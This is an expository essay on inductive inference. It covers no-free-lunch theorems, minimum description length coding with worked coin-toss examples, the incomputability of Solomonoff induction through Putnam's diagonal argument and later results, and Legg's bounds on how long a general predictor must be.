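The no-free-lunch theorems state that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem of a given type, which seems to rule out a general-purpose learner. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a version for classification, where an algorithm sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the rest. With two possible labels, every algorithm gets half of its guesses wrong on average.

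Three items, for example, can be labelled with 0s and 1s in eight ways. Once the algorithm has seen the first two labels, two of the eight remain possible, one with a 0 for the third item and one with a 1. If all eight were equally likely at the start, the first two labels give no information about the third. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, under a uniform average, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow.

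Lattimore and Hutter answer that the average is taken over problems that are almost all random noise. By the counting argument, nearly all labellings of a large set have no description much shorter than the full list of labels. They consider these problems no more interesting than predicting coin tosses, and propose weighting problems by Solomonoff's prior.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below one half, if it is given all but a fixed number of the labels and the set is large enough. The proof depends on a single labelling, which gives every item a 1. Its weight stays above a fixed value as the set grows, while the weight of any other labelling with only 1s in the training data becomes negligible. An algorithm that predicts 1 whenever the training data contains only 1s therefore gains a small advantage. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely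 weak" and doubt that even the best algorithm would do well under this prior without good training data.

This is a good answer to the claim that the theorems prove general-purpose learning impossible, since there is little reason to treat all labellings as equally likely. But the new prior is also an assumption about which problems will turn up. Lattimore and Hutter say that the prior favours no class of structured problems over another, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom to choose the machine.

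Statistical learning theory supports a more limited preference for simplicity, which Sterkenburg defends in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). It applies to classes of rules instead of individual rules, and it does not assume that the truth is simple. If a rule is wrong on more than 10% of cases, the chance that it gets 100 randomly chosen examples all right is less than 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the learner chooses among 100 rules, the chance that at least one such rule passes the test is below 0.3%. With a million rules the same calculation gives no guarantee, because the bound exceeds 1. A learner who wants trustworthy test results therefore has a reason to start with a small class, although that class may not contain an accurate rule. The length of the rules does not affect the bound, which is the same for a hundred long programs as for a hundred short ones.

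## Minimum description length: choosing models with codes that can be computed

Minimum description length (MDL) is a method for choosing between statistical models. The statistician fixes a code in advance and prefers the model that gives the shortest description of the data in that code. Rissanen introduced the method in 1978. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) reports that Kolmogorov's 1965 paper inspired Rissanen, who did not know of Solomonoff's 1964 paper, which already contained suggestions for making the idea practical. Chris Wallace and David Boulton, who had not heard of Kolmogorov complexity, had published a similar method, now known as minimum message length, in 1968.

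Grünwald describes practical MDL as a scaled-down version of Solomonoff's approach. It replaces the programming language with a less expressive code, so some regularities go undetected. For example, a code designed for biased coins cannot compress the first million binary digits of pi, because they contain about as many ones as zeros, although a short program can print them.

### Code lengths and probabilities

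Suppose that half of all days at a weather station are sunny, a quarter are cloudy, an eighth are rainy and an eighth are snowy. The station could report the weather with the self-delimiting codewords 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. The reports take 1.75 bits a day on average, compared with 2 bits if all four codewords had the same length.

In this code, the length of each codeword is minus the logarithm of the probability:

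L(x) = −log₂ P(x)

Every probability distribution has a code that gives an outcome of probability p a length of −log₂ p bits, apart from rounding. Conversely, the lengths L of any self-delimiting code define probabilities 2^−L, as program lengths do. Most probabilities are not powers of one half, so −log₂ p is usually not a whole number. Encoding a long record as a single item requires rounding up only once, which adds less than one bit to the total length.

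This length is also the log loss from the discussion of Solomonoff induction, so a hypothesis that gives a short code for the data would have predicted them well. MDL only compares lengths, so nobody has to write out the codewords.

### Two-part codes

The earliest form of MDL describes the data D in two parts. The first part states a hypothesis H, and the second states the data in the code that H provides:

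total length = L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H)

Minimum description length (MDL) selects the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and to encode the data using it. A more detailed hypothesis usually fits the data better, so the data take fewer bits to encode, but the hypothesis itself takes more bits to state.

Suppose a record of 1,000 coin tosses contains 700 heads. If the hypothesis is a fair coin, each toss takes one bit to encode and there is no parameter to state, so the total is 1,000 bits. If the hypothesis is a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, each head takes 0.51 bits and each tail 1.74 bits, so encoding the record takes about 881 bits.

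The second description must also state the chance of heads, with limited precision. Choosing from 32 evenly spaced values takes 5 bits. The nearest of these values is at most 1/64 away from the observed fraction, and in this example an error of that size adds less than one bit to the encoded data. Choosing from 1,024 values would take 10 bits and shorten the encoded data by less than one bit. With 5 bits for the parameter, the total is 886 bits, so the biased coin gives a much shorter description.

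| Tosses | Heads | Fair coin | Biased coin (data + parameter) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 bits | 881 + 5 = 886 bits | biased coin |
| 1,000 | 520 | 1,000 bits | 999 + 5 = 1,004 bits | fair coin |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 10,000 bits | 9,988 + 7 = 9,995 bits | biased coin |

With 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, the biased-coin model shortens the encoding of the data by only about one bit, which is less than the parameter takes to encode. Its total description is shorter only if there are at least 542 heads or 542 tails, and a fair coin gives a result this uneven less than 1% of the time. In 10,000 tosses, however, 52% heads is enough to favor the biased coin. The bits saved on the data grow in proportion to the number of tosses, while the bits needed for the parameter grow only with the logarithm of that number.

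Grünwald uses this dependence on sample size to answer the objection that the world is too complex for simple models. He regards MDL as a strategy of choosing simple models when data are scarce, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. If the data follow an exponential curve with some noise and the candidates are polynomials, no candidate is correct. As data accumulate, MDL then selects polynomials of increasing degree, which come closer to the curve.

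The two-part code's weakness is that L(H) depends on how the statistician encodes the hypotheses. Someone could reserve a one-bit codeword for a 0.52 chance of heads and give the other values longer codewords. The record with 520 heads would then take about 999.8 bits, so the statistician would choose the biased coin. A similar choice of universal machine gave a random string a one-bit program.

### Universal codes and normalised maximum likelihood

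Rissanen later developed a version of MDL that avoids stating a hypothesis. In this version, a model is a family of hypotheses, such as all possible biases of a coin, and each model has a single code. *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* defines a code as universal for a family if its regret against the family's best member is small, whatever the data. By this definition, the Solomonoff mixture is a universal code for the family of all computable hypotheses.

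Among the universal codes for a family, Rissanen favoured the one with the smallest worst-case regret, called normalised maximum likelihood (NML), which Shtarkov had described in 1987. The calculation starts with the highest probability that any member of the family gives to each possible record. These maxima add up to more than 1, because different records have different best members, so each is divided by their sum.

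Suppose a coin is tossed twice. The best hypothesis for two heads is a coin that always lands heads, which gives that record a probability of 1. Two tails also get a maximum of 1. For heads then tails, or tails then heads, the best hypothesis is a fair coin, which gives a probability of 1/4. The four maxima add up to 2.5, and NML divides each by that sum, giving the records probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Its regret is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits, on every record. Any other code gives at least one record a lower probability than NML does, so its regret on that record is higher.

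The logarithm of the sum is the model's parametric complexity. For 1,000 tosses, the sum is about 40 and its logarithm is 5.3 bits, close to the 5 bits that the two-part code used for the parameter. Grünwald interprets the sum as roughly the number of hypotheses in the model that the data could distinguish, which here means about 40 different biases.

More generally, a well-behaved model with d parameters has a complexity of

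(d/2) · log₂ n + a constant that depends on the model

for n observations. The first term arises because n observations typically determine a parameter to within about 1/√n, and stating a number with that precision takes ½ log₂ n bits. Hutter uses the same reasoning to show that a Bayesian mixture over d continuous parameters has an expected regret that grows at this rate. Each extra parameter therefore costs about 5 bits with a thousand observations and 10 bits with a million.

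The constant can matter when data are few. Grünwald's example compares two laws from psychophysics, the study of how sensations such as brightness depend on physical quantities such as light intensity. Fechner's law models sensation as a logarithmic function of intensity, and Stevens's law models it as a power function, each with two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four observations from Fechner's law with random noise and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of the samples. It can fit a wider range of patterns, so its parametric complexity is higher, and MDL prefers Fechner's law when both fit equally well.

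NML removes the arbitrary choice of L(H) only where the sum is finite. For many models of unbounded quantities the sum is infinite, even for a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, solve this by weighting the parameter values with what they call a luckiness function. The statistician chooses this function, and the description is shorter if the function gives a high weight to the best-fitting values. This choice brings back some of the freedom that NML removed, and the statistician always chooses which models to compare. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) also notes that the refined codes are not always feasible to compute.

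### Coding one prediction at a time

Prequential coding, whose name combines "predictive" and "sequential", needs neither a stated parameter nor a sum over all possible records. It predicts each observation from the earlier ones and adds up the log losses. For coin tosses, Grünwald and Roos suggest estimating the chance of heads as

(heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1)

The four tosses in the record heads, heads, tails, heads then get probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 1/6 and 5/8. Their product is 5/128, which gives a code length of 4.7 bits. Moving the tail to the end changes the individual probabilities but not the product. Without the added ½, the estimated probability of tails after two heads would be 0, and the first tail would need an infinitely long code.

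For the record with 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, this method gives a total of about 887 bits, 5.3 more than the best-fitting coin gives. The extra bits come from poor predictions early in the record, before there are enough tosses to estimate the parameter well.

This is especially useful for neural networks, which may have far more parameters than data points. Suppose a network with a million parameters learns to sort 60,000 images into ten categories. Without any model, the 60,000 labels take about 200,000 bits. The parameters take 16 million bits at 16 bits each, so a two-part code of this kind would rule out the network even if it made no mistakes.

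In a prequential code, the sender and the receiver both have the images and train identical copies of the network on the labels sent so far. The sender uses its copy to encode the next batch of labels, the receiver uses its copy to decode them, and both then train again. If the first 5,000 labels take 2 bits each and the other 55,000 take 0.2 bits each, the total is 21,000 bits. The sender never has to transmit the parameters, but the repeated training can take a lot of computation. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) uses description length to compare the representations that neural networks compute from their inputs, and it lists the prequential approach as one of the three main refinements of MDL.

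### One best model or a mixture

Solomonoff induction averages over all hypotheses, while two-part MDL keeps only the one with the shortest total description. This makes little difference for compression. If a source μ has starting weight w(μ), the two-part description based on μ is −log₂ w(μ) bits longer than μ's own code length, which is also the bound on the mixture's regret. The difference matters more for predictions made from the selected hypotheses.

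In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) study countable classes of hypotheses that include the true source, μ. MDL's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, as the Bayesian mixture's do. But the bound on the total squared error is proportional to 1/w(μ) for MDL and to ln(1/w(μ)) for the mixture, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. If μ has a description of K bits, and therefore a weight of 2^-K, the bound grows in proportion to 2^K for MDL and to K for the mixture.

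They give a simple example in which MDL actually performs this badly. There are 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights, so each has a 10-bit description. One predicts ones forever. The other 1,023 each predict a permanent switch from ones to zeros, at a different position among the first 1,023. The true sequence is all ones.

At each of those positions, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0. One form of MDL compares the shortest description of the data followed by a 0 with the shortest description of the data followed by a 1. Both take 10 bits, so for 1,023 steps it gives each symbol a probability of one half. The squared errors in the probability of a 1 add up to about 256.

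The mixture's prediction depends on how many hypotheses support each symbol. At the start, only one of the 1,024 predicts a 0, so a 0 gets a probability of 1/1,024. This probability rises as the data rule out other hypotheses, but the squared errors add up to only about 0.64. With descriptions of 20 bits instead of 10, MDL's total would be about 262,000, and the mixture's would hardly change.

The consequences are less serious for independent observations such as coin tosses. Poland and Hutter (2006) show in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that the total error can still be exponential in K for some classes of biased coins. But in their earlier paper they describe this as tolerable in practice, because the error at each toss keeps shrinking and the large total comes from adding small errors over a very long time. MDL also has a bound comparable to the mixture's under mild conditions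 on the starting weights.

*Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) examines a version of MDL closer to Solomonoff induction. For each candidate next symbol, the method finds the shortest program whose output begins with the data followed by that symbol. It then predicts the symbol whose program is shortest. Each symbol's score is 2^−d, where d is how many bits longer its program is than the shortest program for the data alone. If a program of L bits prints the whole sequence, the true next symbol gets a score below 1 at most L times. But a false symbol can also get a score of 1, and Hutter's general bound on the total score of false symbols is 2^L.

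He constructs a universal machine on which this happens. One 64-bit program prints zeros forever, and nearly all the other 64-bit programs print some number of zeros and then a 1. The remaining 64-bit string serves as a prefix for running any program of an ordinary machine, so the two machines differ by a short interpreter. On a sequence of zeros, the false symbol 1 gets a score of 1 at each of 2^64 − 2 steps. The probabilities that the mixture on the same machine gives the false symbol add up to only about 44 over all those steps.

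If the data are random, this method's predictions may never converge to the true probabilities. The scores are powers of one half, so after they are rescaled to add up to 1, the predicted probability of heads can be 1/3 or 1/2 but nothing in between. The predictions therefore cannot converge to the true value for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. Hutter does not claim that such failures occur with practical data, and he thinks modest extra assumptions might exclude them.

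Despite these results, most predictors in use select a single model, because averaging over many takes a lot of computation. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting amounts to an approximate search for the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description.

### When none of the models is true

Rissanen rejected the assumption that some distribution in the model had generated the data. He treated models as languages for describing useful properties of data, and a language can be useful without being true. Grünwald gives the example of spam filters based on the "naive Bayes" model, which work well although the model is evidently wrong. But the convergence theorems of Poland and Hutter assume that the true source is in the class. They cite Grünwald and John Langford, who showed in 2004 that both MDL and Bayesian mixtures may fail very badly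 without this assumption.

The regret bound still holds in such cases, so the mixture's log loss remains close to that of the best hypothesis in the class. But the hypothesis with the lowest log loss may be a poor choice for other purposes. Suppose one rule for forecasting rain is right on 85 days out of 100 but always gives its forecast a probability of 99%. Another is right on 75 days and always gives its forecast 70%. Over 100 days, the first rule's code length is about 101 bits and the second's is about 82. MDL selects the second rule, although it makes more mistakes, because log loss heavily penalizes the first rule's overconfidence.

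In this example, a larger model solves the problem. If the statistician estimates the first rule's confidence from the data, the estimate is 85%, and the code length falls to 61 bits plus about 3 for the extra parameter. Grünwald has studied another modification, which multiplies L(D | H) by a factor below 1, so a complicated hypothesis has to save more bits on the data to justify its length. With a factor of one half, the biased coin would need at least 559 heads in 1,000 tosses to beat the fair coin, instead of 542. This guards against complicated hypotheses that fit by chance, but it also delays the discovery of real patterns.

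A wrong model also affects some forms of MDL more than others. Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, analyse prequential codes that predict with the best-fitting parameter so far. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, but the data have a variance of 4. The estimated mean is less accurate than the model implies, and learning it adds about 20 bits to the code length for 1,000 observations instead of 5. If the data have a variance of 1/4, it adds only about 1.25 bits. With two-part, Bayesian and NML codes, the extra length grows at the usual rate of ½ log₂ n in both cases. Grünwald and de Rooij consider the prequential behaviour undesirable for choosing between models, because the penalty for a parameter depends on how the model is wrong.

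## Why the ideal predictor cannot be computed

Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis, and no computer can run it. Practical MDL can run on a computer because it leaves out most hypotheses. This trade-off is unavoidable, because every predictor that a computer can run fails to learn some computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof of this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's work.

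### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Carnap wanted to extend logic from deduction to induction. His inductive logic would assign any hypothesis a "degree of confirmation", the probability that any body of evidence lends to it. Sterkenburg quotes Carnap as doubting that a machine could invent scientific theories but believing that it could often calculate how strongly observations support a given prediction. Putnam treated such a system as a design for a learning machine and made two demands of it, which Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

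The first demand is that the machine learn every computable pattern. If some program prints the sequence of observations, then after enough of them the machine must always give the true next observation a probability above one half. The second demand is that the machine be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow its method.

No computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time. At each step, we calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, given the symbols so far. If this is one half or less, we add a 1, and otherwise we add a 0. The predictor therefore never gives the true next symbol a probability above one half. But the sequence is computable, because a program that contains the predictor can carry out these steps.

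The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol, while another predictor that runs the program for the sequence loses nothing, so the regret grows without limit. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. It uses a supposedly general method to construct a case on which that method fails.

Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 as (ones so far + 1)/(symbols so far + 2), is a simple example. Its estimate starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is a 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the second symbol is a 0, which brings the estimate back to 1/2. The construction goes on to produce 101010…, which Laplace's rule never predicts better than a coin toss would. Adding the hypothesis "repeat 10" to the predictor would fix this case, but the enlarged predictor is also computable, so the construction produces a different sequence on which it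 fails. The program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, which is the basis for the next section's bound on how short a general predictor can be.

Some computable probabilities are real numbers that a program can only approximate, so it may be unable to tell whether one is exactly one half. An approximation to within 0.01 is enough, because the true symbol then gets a probability of at most 0.51 and the predictor still loses at least 0.97 bits on each symbol.

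Carnap replied that he would consider only laws of finite span, in which the probability of an observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. Putnam's example of a computable pattern was a series of objects that are red at the prime-numbered positions. Carnap answered that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law. This is sensible for a working statistician, but it gives up the first demand. Putnam insisted that scientists could discover the prime-number law if it were true, so an adequate account of their reasoning had to allow for it.

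Putnam also thought scientists already had a method that met both demands. They can list hypotheses in the order people propose them and always predict with the first one that fits the data so far. This method settles on the true hypothesis if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg, drawing on earlier work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, objects that the method depends on where the hypotheses come from. If a program generates the list, the whole procedure is computable and fails on a diagonal sequence of its own. If the list contains every computable hypothesis, no program can generate it. A Bayesian mixture that could draw on the same proposals would learn the same patterns, so Putnam's argument counts equally against every method of prediction.

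### Hypotheses that leak probability

By dominance, a mixture over all computable probability distributions learns to predict data from any of them. No computable predictor can do that, so the mixture is not computable. To compute it, a program would have to list all the programs that return a probability for every input and leave out any that run for ever on some input, and no program can produce that list.

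It is easy, however, to list all programs that take a number and may return one, including those that sometimes never answer. Given a number n, a diagonal program runs the nth program on n and adds 1 to the result. This program is itself on the list, say in position 7. Given the input 7, it runs itself on 7, so any answer it returned would have to be one greater than itself. There is no contradiction, because the program runs for ever on that input.

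Solomonoff and Levin used the same idea for probabilities, widening the class of hypotheses to include functions that a program can approach from below, even if it cannot compute them. The Solomonoff mixture M is one of these functions. A program can run all programs side by side and add 2^-L to a total whenever a program of length L has printed x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). The mixture therefore belongs to its own class of hypotheses, which Sterkenburg presents as the purpose of widening the class.

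The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than 100%, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Suppose the programs whose output begins with x have a total weight of 0.10. Of this, 0.06 belongs to programs that print a 0 next, 0.03 to programs that print a 1, and 0.01 to programs that print nothing more. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 60% for a 0 and 30% for a 1, which add up to only 90%.

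If no probability were missing, lower bounds would also provide upper bounds. Once a program had established that a 0 had a probability of at least 60%, a 1 could have at most 40%. By raising both lower bounds, the program could calculate each probability to any desired accuracy. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, a proper probability distribution that can be approximated from below is therefore computable. Putnam's argument would then apply to it, so Solomonoff and Levin could have escaped that argument only by allowing some probability to be missing.

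The missing 10% could be the chance that the data end after x. Sterkenburg doubts this, because if every prediction problem can be coded as a sequence of bits, the end of the data could be coded in the sequence too. He also cites *Value under ignorance in universal artificial intelligence* (2026) by Wyeth and Hutter, who propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The probability of a 1 would then be between 30% and 40%.

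Normalising divides the missing share between the two symbols in proportion to their weights, giving 2/3 and 1/3. Another approach removes every program that eventually stops printing. This makes the calculation harder, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. With a solution to the halting problem, we could tell whether a program will print one more symbol, but not whether it will keep printing for ever.

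### Predictions without a known error

Even if M(x) can be approximated from below, the predictions cannot. The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), and the lower bounds on both numbers rise as the calculation runs, so their ratio can move either way. In the example above, the programs found in the first hour might have a weight of 0.02 for a 1 and 0.01 for a 0, which puts the probability of a 1 at 67%. After a day, the weights might be 0.02 and 0.05, and the estimate would be 29%. The true value is 30%, but the forecaster cannot tell how close either estimate is.

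Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions are only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of estimates that approaches the right value, but the estimates may be too high or too low, and we can't tell from them how close they are. The table below gives their results for different versions of the mixture. The result in the last row was proved for particular universal machines.

| Version of the mixture | Probability of the data so far | Probability of the next symbol |
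|---|---|---|
| With lost probability | approachable from below | limit-computable |
| Normalised | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| Without programs that stop printing | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that the predictions cannot be approached from below. If they could, we could calculate rising lower bounds, side by side, on the mixture's probability of a 1 after no symbols, after one 1, after two 1s and so on, until one of the bounds exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is a computable sequence and the mixture learns every computable sequence. We then write down the run of 1s whose bound exceeded one half and add a 0.

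The procedure then repeats the search from the sequence written so far, trying longer and longer runs of 1s after it. The search succeeds again, because a fixed beginning followed by endless 1s is also computable, and the procedure adds another 0 at that point. Repeating these steps produces a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each at a place where the mixture gave a 1 a probability above one half. The mixture would therefore never learn this sequence, which contradicts the fact that it learns all computable sequences.

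The proof depends on the estimates being lower bounds. Once a lower bound exceeds one half, the true probability does too. An estimate that is only limit-computable could exceed one half at one step and fall below it later, so it would not give the construction a reliable point at which to add the 0.

Leike and Hutter's original proof uses sequences in which every second symbol copies the one before it. On some of these sequences, the mixture's probability for the copied symbol repeatedly falls short of 1 by more than a fixed amount. If the mixture's predictions could be approximated from below, the mixture would have to include a hypothesis that made the same predictions for the uncopied symbols and gave each copy a probability of 1. The mixture's regret against this hypothesis would then be bounded, so these shortfalls would eventually have to stop.

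A weather forecaster who has to publish at six o'clock must stop calculating by then. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the forecaster's whole method is computable, and there is a computable sequence that it never learns. Otherwise, the forecaster cannot follow the method. Sterkenburg uses this point to question whether a limit-computable predictor is really attainable. Leike and Hutter compare limit computation to an "anytime algorithm", which can give a provisional answer whenever it is interrupted. They regard limit-computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, because ordinary computers cannot even approximate anything that lacks it.

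This result also weakens the defence of induction modelled on Reichenbach, which compares the mixture with the best method anyone could use. The comparison would be more convincing if the mixture counted as a usable method. But if all limit-computable predictors count, none of them is best, because for any such predictor the diagonal construction produces a limit-computable sequence that the predictor never learns. According to Sterkenburg, the same is true at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of computability, in which each level can use answers that the level below cannot compute.

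### The ideal as a gold standard

Solomonoff responded to incomputability by calling his method a "gold standard" for induction. Nobody can run the full method, but a computer can approximate it by considering only programs up to a certain length and running each for a limited number of steps. As these limits rise, the result approaches the ideal. On this view, faster computers allow better approximations, and progress in machine learning may be progress towards Solomonoff induction.

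Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation if someone chooses the machine and the limits to suit it. For example, a gambler's rule might always give a probability of 90% to whichever symbol has appeared less often. One can build a universal machine on which this rule has the description 0, and every other hypothesis has a description that begins with a 1 and a thousand filler bits. If the approximation then ignores descriptions longer than a thousand bits, only the gambler's rule remains. A predictor can therefore approximate Solomonoff induction in this sense and still predict very badly.

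The gambler's rule would not last if the limits kept rising on that machine, because every other computable hypothesis would eventually enter the mixture. This property is distinctive, but it belongs to the whole series of approximations on one fixed machine. A person can use only one approximation at a time, and each is a computable predictor that fails to learn some computable pattern. The convergence theorem does not show which approximation will predict better next year.

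Someone could choose a natural machine and reasonable limits, but the reasons for that choice would have to come from outside the theory. Sterkenburg thinks these reasons would look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias, a set of assumptions that leads a learning method to prefer some patterns before seeing any data. Without such reasons, he says, the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends studying a method's biases and asking which kinds of data they suit.

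### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that two common replies to critics of Solomonoff induction are incompatible. The first answers the complaint that predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, and it says that predictors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. The second answers the complaint that nobody can compute the predictions, and it says that people can use approximations. Neth considers the replies incompatible because the approximations need not converge.

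The first reply works for the full mixtures because each of them dominates the others. If one mixture gives an event a positive probability, so do all the others, which makes their predictions converge with probability 1. Computable predictors need not agree on which events have positive probability. By Putnam's construction, each computable predictor gives some computable infinite sequence a probability of zero, since the probability of the first n symbols is at most 2^-n. Another computable predictor may give that sequence a positive probability.

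Laplace's rule again provides an example. Suppose a second predictor gives half its starting weight to Laplace's rule and half to "repeat 10". After 1010101010, Laplace's rule still gives each symbol a probability of one half, while the second predictor gives a 1 a probability of about 99.98%. If the pattern continues forever, their predictions never converge, and the second predictor gave that outcome a probability of one half at the start. By Sterkenburg's argument, someone could describe both predictors as approximations of Solomonoff induction.

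A defender could restrict the choice to approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. But those approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. That assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such further assumptions.

Another response is that a person's real probabilities are those given by the full mixture, and the approximations only estimate them. If two approximations failed to converge, that would be a defect in the approximations, not in the probabilities. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts that anyone can have such probabilities. A brain or a computer can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make an uncomputable prior the one it actually has.

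The most promising defence drops the claim that anyone has to adopt the ideal. Sterkenburg compares this defence to ideal epistemology, the search for standards of rational belief that no limited mind could fully meet, which the philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended. Nobody can check that all of their beliefs are consistent, for example, but consistency is still a reasonable standard, and removing a contradiction brings a person closer to it. By analogy, Solomonoff's predictions are not a bad standard just because nobody can compute them.

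This is a good answer to the complaint about incomputability. The regret bound also makes the ideal a definite benchmark, since no computable predictor can beat it by more than the length of that predictor's shortest program. But the analogy with consistency fails because the ideal depends on the choice of machine. The standard of consistency is the same for everyone, whereas a change that brings a predictor closer to one machine's mixture may take it further from another's.

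### A world that contains the predictor

The convergence theorem assumes that the source of the data is computable. This assumption can fail when the source contains a predictor as powerful as the one predicting it. Suppose two players repeatedly choose 0 or 1. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Each uses the full Solomonoff mixture to predict the other's next choice and then picks the better response. The first player's data depend on the second player's exact predictions, which no program can compute, so the first player's mixture may contain no hypothesis that describes the second player correctly.

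The diagonal construction gives an extreme case, in which the environment always produces the symbol to which the ideal predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol. This does not contradict the regret bound, because no computable predictor can have a bounded total loss on the sequence either. If one could, the ideal predictor would do nearly as well.

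The mixture M is one of its own hypotheses, since it can be approximated from below. A problem arises when another agent acts on M's predictions, because those can be computed only in the limit. A mixture over computable probability distributions alone has a more basic problem, since Putnam's argument shows that the mixture lies outside its own class. In either case, the predictor may still do well against an equally powerful agent whose behaviour settles into a computable pattern, but the theorem does not guarantee that this will happen.

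Reflective oracles are one way to let a predictor's hypotheses include predictors as powerful as itself. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may call the same oracle, such as whether a program prints a 1 with probability greater than one half. When the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

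This exception blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print a 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print a 0, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always print a 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, where a random answer is allowed. A fixed-point theorem shows that consistent answers exist for all such programs at once.

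Predictors that query a reflective oracle can therefore include one another among their hypotheses. These predictors are still ideals, because no program can compute a reflective oracle, although some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

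## Why a general predictor must be a long program

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but one might learn all the simple ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short program could do that. He proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be about n bits long, and concluded that very powerful prediction programs, and very powerful learning agents in general, are necessarily complex.

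### What counts as learning

Legg's predictors are programs that read the symbols so far and always return a guess, 0 or 1, for the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if every guess is right from some point on. It may use any amount of time, memory and data, and nobody has to know when it has made its last mistake. The complexity of an endless sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

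This is a lenient standard, since a predictor can be wrong about the first trillion symbols and still pass. The leniency strengthens Legg's impossibility results, because a predictor that fails this test would also fail any stricter one. It also weakens his positive results, because a predictor that passes may still fail a stricter test.

Some very short predictors can learn sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a sequence that records a million coin tosses and then continues with zeros forever almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. A predictor that always guesses 0 makes about half a million mistakes on the tosses and none after that, so it learns the sequence.

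A slightly longer predictor looks for the shortest block whose repetition fits the data. It learns every repeating sequence, including one that repeats the same million random bits. Its program doesn't have to contain those bits, because it can copy them from the data.

Legg notes that a simple predictor can even learn all primitive recursive sequences. Such a sequence can be computed by a program in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Every program of this kind finishes, so the predictor can go through them in order and use the first one that matches the terms seen so far.

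### Every predictor fails on a sequence about as complex as itself

A program that generates the previous section's diagonal sequence needs only the predictor and a fixed piece of code that flips its guesses. The predictor therefore gets every symbol wrong on a sequence hardly more complex than itself.

Suppose the predictor takes 900 bits and the flipping code takes 50. The diagonal sequence then has a complexity of at most 950, so this predictor does not learn every sequence of complexity up to 950. In general, if a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then

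K(p) > n − c

where c is the length of the flipping code, which is the same for every predictor and every n.

### A predictor that stores one number

Legg also shows that a predictor of about this length exists. A predictor that simply ran all programs of up to n bits and used one that agreed with the data could wait forever, because some of these programs stop printing and there is no general method for telling whether they will ever print again.

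Legg's solution is to store the number of programs of up to n bits that print endless sequences. Suppose there are six programs of up to n bits. Four print forever, one prints three symbols and stops, and one never prints anything. To guess the symbol after the first k, the predictor runs all six in parallel until any four have printed k + 1 symbols. It then picks one of those four whose first k symbols match the data, and guesses that program's next symbol.

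The predictor's first few guesses may be wrong, because the four programs it finds may include the one that stops after three symbols and leave out a slower one. From the fourth symbol on, the program that stopped produces no output, so the predictor always finds the right four. Different sequences differ somewhere, so enough data will single out the true one.

The stored number is less than 2^(n+1), so it takes n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log n bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus some fixed code, while the lower bound is 1,000 bits minus a constant.

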